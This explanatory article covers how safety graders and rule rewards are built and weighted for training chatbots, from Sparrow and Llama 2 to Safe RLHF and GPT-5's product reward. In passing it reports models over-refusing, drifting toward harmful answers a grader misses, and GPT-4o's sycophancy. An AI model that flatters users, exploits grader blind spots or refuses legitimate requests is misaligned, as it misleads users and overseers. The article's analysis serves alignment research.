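"Fully complies" probably comes last because the grader has to judge whether an answer is complete and accurate, which may require knowing the subject as well as the model that wrote the answer does. The others depend on where to draw a line, for example between encouraging someone to talk to a friend and prescribing a solution. The grader scored only 90.9% on apologies, so even a question that is easy to state can be hard to answer consistently.

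A weak grader mainly harms people with legitimate requests, because the model trained with it refuses too often. When Mu and colleagues trained medium-sized models with each of the four graders, safety stayed about the same, while over-refusal fell as the graders grew. Even with the smallest grader, the reward usually ranked an ideal hard refusal first, but on requests that the model should answer, it ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in about a third of comparisons. These ranking errors suggest that the model refuses too much because its training signal is fairly consistent about when to refuse but unreliable about when to help.

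The style of hard refusals followed a different pattern, worsening with mid-sized graders and recovering with the largest. Mu and colleagues think the smallest graders mainly rewarded refusing, which the model learned to do well. Better graders taught it to refuse less often but couldn't recognise good style, and only the largest could do both.

### When violations are rare

A grader with 97% accuracy can still be wrong most of the time when it flags a violation. Suppose a grader correctly classifies 96.9% of both violating and clean answers, and 2% of the model's answers contain disallowed content. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 violate the policy, and the grader catches 194 of them. It also wrongly flags 304 of the 9,800 clean answers, or 3.1%. In total it flags 498 answers, and 61% of those flags are false.

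In general, if a share $p$ of answers violate the policy, the grader catches a share $s$ of the violations, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean answers, then

$$\text{share of flags that are false} = \frac{(1-p)f}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

If the share of answers that violate the policy falls from 20% to 0.5%, the share of the same grader's flags that are false rises from 11% to 86%. Its flags therefore become less reliable as training reduces violations.

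The harm from the grader's errors depends on what kind they are. If the rule reward subtracts $w$ points for a flag, a violating answer loses $0.969w$ on average and a clean one loses $0.031w$. The gap is $0.938w$, close to the $w$ that a perfect grader would give. Reinforcement learning averages over many answers, so random errors mostly add noise, and the model still learns that violations receive lower rewards.

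Real errors tend to follow a pattern, though. For example, a grader might flag any answer that names a lethal dose. A nurse who asks for the maximum safe amount of a painkiller should get a clear reply, but every clear reply loses $w$ points, and the model can avoid the penalty by being vague or refusing. Such false flags train the model to over-refuse. They are especially harmful when few answers violate the policy, because most penalties then fall on harmless answers.

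A missed violation has the opposite effect. The answer keeps its full preference score, which may be high if the answer is detailed and useful, so training makes similar answers more common. If the grader recognises a bomb recipe written as a list of steps but misses one written as a story, the model may drift towards stories because they score better. The developer may not notice for some time, since an evaluation that uses the same grader will miss the same stories. A grader's overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, so developers need to know how many violations it misses and how many clean answers it flags, preferably for each category of request.

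### Classifiers and policy-reading graders since 2025

Much of the recent progress on graders comes from content moderation, where companies screen users' messages and chatbots' answers. These screening tools are often called guard models, and developers can also use them to supply rewards. They use more powerful versions of both older approaches.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers trained on 1.19 million examples. That was far too many to label comfortably by hand, so the team decided many of the labels by combining votes from several language models. It checked this method against a small hand-labelled set. The team also paired unsafe requests with similarly worded safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of an unsafe request.

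The mix of safe and unsafe training examples affected how strict the classifier was. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, the classifier began to accept some borderline cases it had previously flagged. The team used this effect to train strict and lenient versions, and labelled examples "controversial" where the two disagreed. Developers can choose whether to count controversial answers as unsafe. This is more convenient than retraining, but coarse, because a single setting covers everything from violence to copyright.

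On seven tests of whether an answer is harmful, the four-billion-parameter version in its strict mode had F1 scores between 69.8 and 92.7. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of violations that a grader catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Part of that range arises because each test follows its own policy on what counts as unsafe. F1 also depends on how common violations are. The hypothetical grader above would score 93 on a test where 20% of answers violate the policy and 56 on one where 2% do. A high F1 on a test with many harmful answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the grader's flags will be late in training.

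OpenAI has moved towards graders that read the policy and reason about it before they decide. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, released with OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), take the policy as an input, so developers can revise the policy without retraining the models. They are public versions of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. Mu and colleagues' grader, by contrast, had no special training for the task and answered yes or no without reasoning first.

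OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from three tests. In the first, the grader received several policies at once and was counted as correct only if it matched the expert labels on all of them. The other two tests use moderation datasets.

| Grader | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
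|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because a grader has to get every policy right at once. A grader that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. The extra training helped most on this test. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. A grader that reads the policy is easier to update, but this may matter little to a developer with a stable policy and plenty of labels.

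A grader may not always need special training. *AdaGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model with optional reasoning, reports an overall F1 of 90.3 for its own model and 90.5 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose Google model with no special training for moderation, also scored 90.3. Prompting a good general model, as Mu and colleagues did, remains a reasonable choice.

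Reasoning doesn't reliably improve the judgements. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) tested one guard model on custom policies with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for a game but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for film. For graders that read a policy without reasoning, changing the order of the rules can shift accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points, according to *LPG* (2026). Asking about one rule at a time should reduce this problem. Shieldstral, a recent guard model with three billion parameters, works this way. In the tests in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), it received the full policy for the social network Bluesky and answered ten separate questions about each post, one for each type of harm.

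Speed matters because the grader has to make many judgements. If Mu and colleagues' grader judged every relevant proposition separately for one answer to each of their 5,871 training prompts, it would make about 84,000 judgements. *LPG* found that guard models that write out their reasoning run more than ten times slower than those that don't. To avoid this delay, *RealGuard* (2026) keeps the reasoning inside the network instead of writing it out as text. It reports decisions in 27 to 57 milliseconds, 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, an earlier model that writes out its reasoning.

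For some subjects, including biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers that rarely miss anything relevant, and sends only what they select to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Screening also reduces the share of flags that are false. If a first classifier passes on 99% of violations and 10% of clean answers, the 2% of violations in the earlier example become 17% of what the second grader sees. The share of flags that are false falls from 61% to about 14%, if the two graders make their mistakes independently.

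Guard models have begun to replace hand-built sets of propositions in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, took their safety rewards from Qwen3Guard, in a design modelled on Mu and colleagues' work. A safe answer to a harmful request earned 1.5 points. For harmless requests that only sounded sensitive, a safe answer earned 0.5, plus another 1.0 if Qwen3Guard classified it as complying. This saved them from writing and tuning prompts for many propositions, but the safety part of the reward then followed Qwen3Guard's policy and did not measure whether a refusal was curt, kind or judgemental. Wang and colleagues also used Qwen3Guard to evaluate the finished models, so any harmful answers it missed during training could also have passed the final test.

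## Adding the rule reward to the preference reward and setting its weight

Adding the grader's judgements to the preference score is simple, but deciding how many points to subtract for a broken rule is hard. If the penalty is too small, the model keeps breaking the rule whenever people would like the result. If it is too large, the grader's mistakes outweigh what the preference reward model has learned about good answers.

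### Why a plain sum fails

The two scores have different scales. Sparrow's rule model returns a probability between 0 and 1, while a preference score has no fixed range. A 1-point lead in preference score means people would choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a 5-point lead means 99.3%. If a developer simply added the two scores, a violation would lower the total by at most 1 point, which a modest gain in helpfulness would offset.

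Preference scores also have a different baseline for each prompt. Answers to a baking question might score around 4 and answers to a weapons question around 1, regardless of their quality. Mu and colleagues therefore subtracted the ideal answer's score from the other scores for the same prompt when they examined how rewards were distributed.

Even on a common scale, the preference score may put the answers in the wrong order. Mu and colleagues trained their preference reward model only on helpfulness comparisons from conversations with no requests for unsafe content. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, its scores did not separate ideal refusals from bad ones, or either kind from disallowed content. This is understandable, since a thorough guide to writing malware has much in common with a thorough guide to a harmless task. Rescaling the preference scores leaves their order unchanged,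 so the rule reward has to be large enough to reverse the order wherever it is wrong.

### Sparrow's normalised scores

Glaese and colleagues dealt with the difference in scale. Their training program kept a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each score and replaced the raw score $R$ with

$$\tilde R = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If recent preference scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, an answer that scores 5 gets +1. The reward for Sparrow's answer $y$ in conversation $x$ was then

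$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = \tilde R_{\text{preference}}(x,y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde R_{\text{rule}_i}(x,y) - \lambda T - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}$$

The first term stands for the scores of two preference models, trained on slightly different data. The second term averages the scores for the $n$ rules. The last two terms deduct a small amount for each of the answer's $T$ tokens, to discourage rambling, and a large amount if its format is invalid.

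Normalising the scores produces a weight for each rule that nobody chose directly. Suppose the rule model outputs only 0 or 1, and a share $p$ of recent answers break a certain rule. The standard deviation of that rule's score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so breaking the rule costs

$$\frac{1}{n\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

With 23 rules, the penalty for breaking one is about 0.11 when a fifth of recent answers break it and about 0.44 when only 1% do. The larger penalty continues to discourage violations as they become rare, but it also means false flags reduce the reward more just when most flags are false.

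Both penalties are small next to the preference term, where an answer one standard deviation above average gains a full point. An answer that breaks one rule can therefore outscore an answer that breaks none if its preference score is high enough. The real penalties were probably larger than calculated here, because a bad answer often breaks several rules at once. The running standard deviation $\sigma$ also covers answers to different prompts, so if some prompts get much higher preference scores than others, $\sigma$ increases and the preference term shows a smaller gap between good and bad answers to the same prompt.

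Even so, Glaese and colleagues found that adding the rule reward to the preference reward lowered the violation rate. When they trained a model on the preference reward alone, people liked its answers much more than the untrained chatbot's, but also found it easier to make the model break rules. Including hostile conversations among the training prompts also lowered the violation rate. Doing both lowered it the most, and people still clearly preferred the trained model's answers. In tests of the finished Sparrow, people who tried to make it break a particular rule succeeded 8% of the time.

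### Fitting the weights to ranked answers

Mu and colleagues point out that Sparrow's method has no step to ensure that the combined reward ranks answers correctly. They built their own method around that step. Their total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{preference}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The features $\phi_i$ are the grader's probabilities for the relevant propositions and the five classes. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the response type. Each weight $w_i$ is the number of points the answer gains or loses when $\phi_i = 1$.

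To find the weights, the team needed sets of answers with a known order. It generated four answers for each prompt, in the same way as those for tuning the grader. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, for example, the set might contain an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and an answer with the disallowed content. The ranking followed from the behaviour policy, so no person had to compare the answers.

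The fitting program minimises a hinge loss over all pairs in which answer $y_a$ ranks above answer $y_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D}\max\big(0,\;1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

If the better answer leads by at least 1 point, the pair adds nothing to the loss. If it leads by 0.4, the pair adds 0.6, and if it trails by 2, the pair adds 3. Only the weights change while the preference scores stay fixed.

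The hinge loss suits this job better than the logistic loss used to train preference reward models. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so a larger lead always reduces it further, whereas the hinge loss is zero once the lead reaches 1 point. Mu and colleagues also used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during fitting, and chose the strongest setting that didn't increase ranking errors on test prompts. OpenAI describes the aim as enforcing the safety preferences without changing the final score more than necessary, so that the preference reward can still guide things like writing style.

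Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. Mu and colleagues used all their training prompts, but found that about 300 per category were enough for a low rate of ranking errors. They tested this only on the rankings and didn't report training a chatbot with weights from the smaller sets.

Quick fitting matters because the weights suit only one preference reward model. If a developer retrains that model, the gaps that the rule reward has to overcome will change, and the old weights may be too weak or too strong. A rule reward can also correct a chatbot that refuses too much as well as one that refuses too little. One preference reward model favoured refusals after learning from human safety labels, and adding a rule reward to it raised the share of allowed requests that the chatbot answered from 75.3% to 91.7%.

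A developer can check the combined reward before starting reinforcement learning, using prompts that were not used in the fitting. Mu and colleagues counted how often a flawed answer outscored the ideal one. A preference score unrelated to refusal quality would get about half of these comparisons wrong. The fitted rule reward greatly reduced errors for all three response types, to about 1.5% or less with the largest grader.

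These error rates may be a little too low, because the grader that supplies the features also helped to check the synthetic answers. If the grader misses a certain kind of disallowed answer, the program may discard such answers as failed attempts, and the test will contain mainly the kinds that the grader recognises.

A single set of weights also has to cover every prompt with the same response type. If the preference reward is 1 point higher for the harmful answer on most prompts but 6 points higher on a few, weights set to correct the typical gap will leave the harmful answer ranked higher on those few. Mu and colleagues suggest adding features or replacing the weighted sum with a non-linear model if the test shows too many errors.

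### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for malicious code and the model can give three answers. The preference reward model scores an ideal refusal at 0.2, a judgemental refusal at 0.5 and the code at 1.4. The developer first tries weights of +1 for the ideal class, −1/3 for the unacceptable class (the judgemental refusal) and −1 for the disallowed class (the code). The grader is certain which class each answer belongs to. The table shows each answer's total reward under these weights, under the same weights multiplied by ten, and under a third set (+1, −0.3 and −2.2) that satisfies the hinge loss. All the numbers are invented.

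| Answer | Preference score | Total, first weights | Total, weights × 10 | Total, third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 0.2 | 1.2 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0.5 | 0.17 | −2.83 | 0.2 |
| Malicious code | 1.4 | 0.4 | −8.6 | −0.8 |

With the first weights, the ideal refusal wins, but the code still beats the judgemental refusal. The three pairs contribute to the hinge loss as follows:

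- The ideal refusal leads the judgemental one by 1.03, so this pair adds 0.
- The ideal refusal leads the code by 0.8, which adds 0.2.
- The judgemental refusal trails the code by 0.23, which adds 1.23.

The average is 0.48. Both pairs that add to the loss include the code, so the fitting program lowers the weight for disallowed content more than it changes any other weight. In the third set, each answer scores exactly 1 point higher than the next, and the loss is zero.

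The count of ranking errors would have missed the problem with the first weights. It includes only comparisons with the ideal answer, and the ideal refusal beat both of the others. Yet the order of the other two can matter a great deal. In theory, a model that fully maximises the reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{total}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

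With $\beta$ at 0.05, a lead of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 106. If the model initially wrote judgemental refusals a hundred times as often as malicious code, it would end up writing both about equally often. The ideal refusal would beat both by far more, but only if the model produced it often enough during training for its reward to have an effect.

Multiplying the weights by ten puts all three answers in the right order and brings the hinge loss to zero, but it also magnifies the effect of the grader's uncertainty. If the grader gives a good answer a 10% probability of being disallowed and a 90% probability of being ideal, the rule reward for that answer falls from 10 to 8, a drop larger than the whole preference spread of 1.2. The same doubt would lower the reward by 0.2 with the first set of weights and by 0.32 with the third.

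Such a doubt can determine whether the nurse who asks about a painkiller gets a precise answer or a vague one. Suppose the precise answer's preference score is 1.2 higher, but the grader gives that answer a 10% probability of being disallowed. If both answers would otherwise count as ideal, the vague answer's total reward is 0.8 higher under the large weights, but the precise answer's is 0.88 higher under the third set.

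### What the weights did in training

Mu and colleagues tested hand-set weights by training medium-sized models. They spaced the class weights evenly, from +1 for ideal responses to −1 for responses with disallowed content, and used the same weights for every response type. They then tried multiplying these weights by ten. In other runs, they removed the rule reward, or removed the preference score only on safety-related prompts.

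| Reward on safety-related prompts | Answers free of disallowed content | Allowed requests answered | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Preference score + hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Preference score + fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Preference score + hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Rule reward only | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |

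(The paper's appendix labels the first two columns of results the other way round, but its discussion of the hand-set weights makes sense only in this order.)

The last column shows most clearly how the two rewards conflict. After training on examples of ideal answers, but before reinforcement learning, the model gave 56.2% of its hard refusals in the ideal style. Reinforcement learning with the preference reward alone reduced this to zero. Adding the rule reward with small hand-set weights made the model safer but barely improved its refusal style. These weights scored an ideal refusal only two thirds of a point above one with minor style flaws, and the preference reward model probably gave longer, friendlier refusals a bigger advantage than that. The weight a rule needs therefore depends on how strongly the preference reward favours answers that break it.

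The large hand-set weights produced a safer model than the fitted weights did, but it refused 12.3% of allowed requests, about twice as many, and the style of its refusals was no better. A developer who fears harmful answers much more than needless refusals might still choose it, because it was almost as safe as the team's model trained on human safety labels and refused far fewer allowed requests. It looks like a worse choice for a general chatbot, because the extra refusals affect the majority of users, who never ask for anything harmful.

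The comparison doesn't show that the size of the weights alone made the difference, because the hand-set weights covered only the five classes, while the fitted ones could also penalise individual propositions, such as a mention of a policy. Some of the differences are also small. The fitted weights gave a safety score 1.7 points below that of the small hand-set weights, a difference within the margin of error. Each figure is an average over five checkpoints from late in training, so the margins of error don't show how much the results would vary between repeated training runs.

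Without the preference score on safety-related prompts, the model answered 91.3% of allowed requests instead of 93.7%, a gap not much larger than the margin of error. But the test could easily have missed a loss of quality, because it only measures whether the model refused and counts a clumsy or incomplete answer the same as an excellent one. The rule reward does include a proposition for complete and accurate answers, but the largest grader was less accurate on that proposition than on any other.

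### Points set by hand in a 2026 system

Developers still set weights by hand when they have no preference score to overcome. In Adaptive Safe Context Learning, the method that Wang and colleagues trained with Qwen3Guard's safety judgements, a model can look up relevant safety rules while it reasons about a request. The reward is

$$R = P_h\,P_f\,(R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

where $R_s$ is the score for safety, $R_c$ is the score for complying with a harmless request, and $P_r$ is 0.4 for each faulty attempt to look up a rule. $P_h$ reduces the whole reward to zero if the model invents rules that it never looked up, and $P_f$ penalises a badly formatted answer. If the model avoids all these faults, the points are as follows:

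| Request | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 0 |
| Harmless but sensitive | Safe and complies | 1.5 |
| Harmless but sensitive | Unsafe but complies | 1.0 |
| Harmless but sensitive | Safe refusal | 0.5 |

These points imply a judgement about which mistakes are worse. On a harmless request, an answer that Qwen3Guard labels unsafe earns twice as much as a refusal, so answering still earns more than refusing when Qwen3Guard wrongly flags the answer.

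Hand-set points are easier to use here because the training algorithm removes their scale. The algorithm, GRPO, writes a group of answers to each prompt and adjusts the model according to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G}$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Multiplying all the points by ten would change nothing. Wang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, so the reward didn't have to balance anything outside the formula. On the smallest model they tested, reinforcement learning with these points reduced over-refusal from 16.3% to 4.4% and raised the safety score from 96.0% to 99.1%.

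The same normalisation can give a small penalty a large effect. Wang and colleagues noticed that the model was consulting the rules more and more often, so they deducted 0.1 points whenever it did so on a harmless but sensitive request. They hoped it would learn to consult the rules only when necessary, but in fewer than 50 training steps it stopped consulting them on such requests altogether.

The formula suggests why. Suppose a group has eight safe, compliant answers, four of which involved looking up a rule. Those four score 1.4 and the others 1.5. The mean is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the normalised scores are −1 and +1, the same as they would be if the penalty were a full point. When the answers are otherwise equally good, the penalty is the only difference the model can learn from. Over-refusal rose to 5.5%, and Wang and colleagues instead gave more weight in training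 to whichever behaviour was less common in the group.

Since the points don't reflect style, writing quality depends on the model's earlier training. The team tested general ability on mathematics, science and multiple-choice questions, which wouldn't reveal a decline in writing.

### When a new reward weakens an old one

A developer can shift the balance between rewards without changing the existing weights. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

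OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

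Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, so training favours honesty. A new reward based on user ratings gives them 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Adding the two rewards gives totals of 1.1 and 1.3, so training now favours flattery. The primary reward still scores the honest answer 0.6 higher, but the new reward scores it 0.8 lower.

Normalising the total would not restore the preference reward's original influence. If the preference and rule rewards are independent and vary equally, adding the rule reward multiplies the standard deviation of the total by about 1.41. Normalising then shrinks any difference in preference reward between two responses to 71% of its former size, even on prompts where the rule reward is neutral.

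OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the reward weights or a test that isolated the new reward. It also didn't say whether the primary reward included rules. The case is still relevant to rule rewards because OpenAI says that the relative weighting of reward signals shapes the model's final behaviour. If a developer fits rule weights to a preference score and later adds a rating-based reward, the rule weights no longer match the combined reward they are supposed to correct.

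Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. These user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were likely to favour the behaviour that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

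A check like the one Mu and colleagues ran on their combined reward might have caught the sycophancy problem before training. It would have needed pairs of honest and flattering answers, scored by the sum of all the rewards. Someone would have had to anticipate sycophancy to write those pairs, but OpenAI had already been discussing the risk internally for some time.

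## Multiplying, gating or constraining instead of adding

A sum puts a price on breaking a rule, and a sufficiently helpful answer can cover the price and still score highest. Suppose a user asks how professional car thieves work. A full set of instructions scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a broad overview of well-known methods scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.2 and 1. (These numbers are invented.) If $h$ is helpfulness, $s$ is safety and $w$ is the weight on safety, the reward is

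$$R = h + ws$$

The instructions score 0.3 higher than the overview on helpfulness and 0.8 lower on safety, so they have the highest total whenever $w$ is below 0.375. With $w$ at 0.3, the totals are 0.96 for the instructions, 0.90 for the overview and 0.50 for the refusal.

Weights like those Mu and colleagues fitted prevent this on most prompts, but a high enough helpfulness score can still outweigh the penalty, and very large weights increase the effect of the grader's mistakes. Other developers have changed the formula instead.

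### Switching to the safety score

A gate uses either the helpfulness score or the safety score and never adds them. Meta used one in the last rounds of training Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots that it describes in *Llama 2* (2023). It trained one reward model for helpfulness ($R_h$) and another for safety ($R_s$), and combined them with this rule:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if prompt } x \text{ is tagged as risky, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

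Meta tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. Training uses only the safety score on those prompts. On all others, it uses the helpfulness score unless the safety score is below 0.15, in which case it uses the safety score. It then applies the logit function, $\ln\big(R_c/(1-R_c)\big)$, to the chosen score $R_c$, normalises the result and subtracts the KL penalty.

On a tagged prompt, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a violation. The car-theft instructions would get 0.2, while the overview and the refusal would both get 1. The drawback of this tie is that the model isn't rewarded for writing the overview instead of refusing. Meta's safety reward model may have reduced this problem a little. About 10% of its training data came from helpfulness comparisons, and Meta found that these made it better at ranking two safe answers.

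On an untagged prompt, the instructions would get the higher reward, 0.9, because their safety score is just above the threshold of 0.15. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. The other 45% would keep their full helpfulness score on any prompt that Meta had failed to tag.

On untagged prompts, the threshold also makes the reward jump. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.15. Above the threshold, making the answer safer doesn't increase its reward. The rule can also give a harmful answer a higher reward than a harmless one. A harmful answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, while a perfectly safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05.

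Both of Meta's scores come from human comparisons, about 1.4 million in total. For safety, annotators followed a separate set of guidelines, chose the better of two answers and labelled which answers were safe. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. The safety reward model agreed with annotators 94.3% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, but only 64.5% overall. As with DeepSeek's safety model, any written rule affected the chatbot only through these labels.

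### Capping the average violation

A developer can also choose how much violation to tolerate and let the training program set the penalty. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does this with a preference reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$, which scores more harmful answers higher.

Crowdworkers provided the data for both. They labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the two questions made them easier to answer. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

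A limit on harm needs a score with a meaningful zero, which an ordinary preference reward model lacks because it learns only differences. Dai and colleagues therefore added two terms to the usual pairwise loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(z_w\,C(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(z_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and each label $z$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term trains the cost model to rank the two answers. The other terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below zero.

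Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the team limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The developer sets $d$, which was 0 in the first of three training rounds. In the other two it was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

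The training program enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty weight that changes during training. At any moment, the model is learning to maximise $R - \lambda C$, which is still a sum. After each step, the program compares a running average of recent costs with the limit and updates the weight:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

where $\alpha$ controls the speed of the change. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.04 and $d$ is 3, as at the start of the third round. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, and $\lambda$ rises to $e^{0.08}$, or about 1.08. If the average cost is −5, $\lambda$ falls to 0.92. Because the change is multiplied by $\lambda$ itself, the weight rises faster than it falls. Ten steps at an average cost of −1 would raise it to about 4.0, while ten steps at −5 would lower it only to about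 0.55.

Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%. The final model's Elo rating, a score calculated from people's head-to-head comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. These gains also reflect new training data, including prompts researchers wrote to break the earlier versions.

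A comparison with fixed weights is better evidence for the constraint itself. The team trained models on $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less put too much emphasis on helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more put too much on harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements were still smaller than with the adjustable weight, according to GPT-4's judgments of the answers.

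In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final value of $\lambda$ should lead to the same best possible model. The constraint probably helps because it finds a suitable weight without a long search and lets the weight change as the model improves. A developer can also state a limit on average harm more easily than say how many points of helpfulness a violation is worth.

The average is also the method's main weakness. If nine answers have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 15, the average is −3 and the model meets the limit despite a severe violation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the limit. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while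 the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes returning to a fixed penalty.

All of these limits depend on the accuracy of the cost model, which in the third round classified 85.9% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. The language models also gave answers that combined refusing with helping. When a tester asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model refused, discussed which weapons would suit different situations, and then refused again. Dai and colleagues regarded such answers as a stage in a model becoming both more helpful and more harmless.

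### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for an answer as

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. The next table applies the sum, Meta's gate and the product to the three answers about car theft. The gate's scores are those before stretching and normalising, which don't change the order.

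| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Sum ($w=1$) | Gate, untagged prompt | Gate, tagged prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Broad overview | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The sum and the product rank the answers in the same order, with similar gaps. The overview scores 0.4 higher than the refusal under both formulas, and it scores higher than the instructions by 0.5 under the sum and 0.42 under the product. A well-chosen sum can therefore have nearly the same effect as a product on a given prompt.

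The product is less sensitive to the scale of the scores. If the helpfulness model gave scores three times as high, the sums would be 2.9, 2.8 and 1.6, and the instructions would get the highest reward. The products would all triple, so their order wouldn't change. The product also limits the reward for a violation. When both scores are between 0 and 1, their product is never larger than the smaller score, so an answer with a safety score of 0.2 can't get a reward above 0.2, however helpful it is.

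Helpfulness can still make up for a mild violation. If a slightly less detailed version of the instructions scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, its reward would be 0.72, higher than that of the fully compliant overview. Only a safety score of zero prevents helpfulness from compensating at all, so the method depends heavily on how strictly the safety model scores borderline answers.

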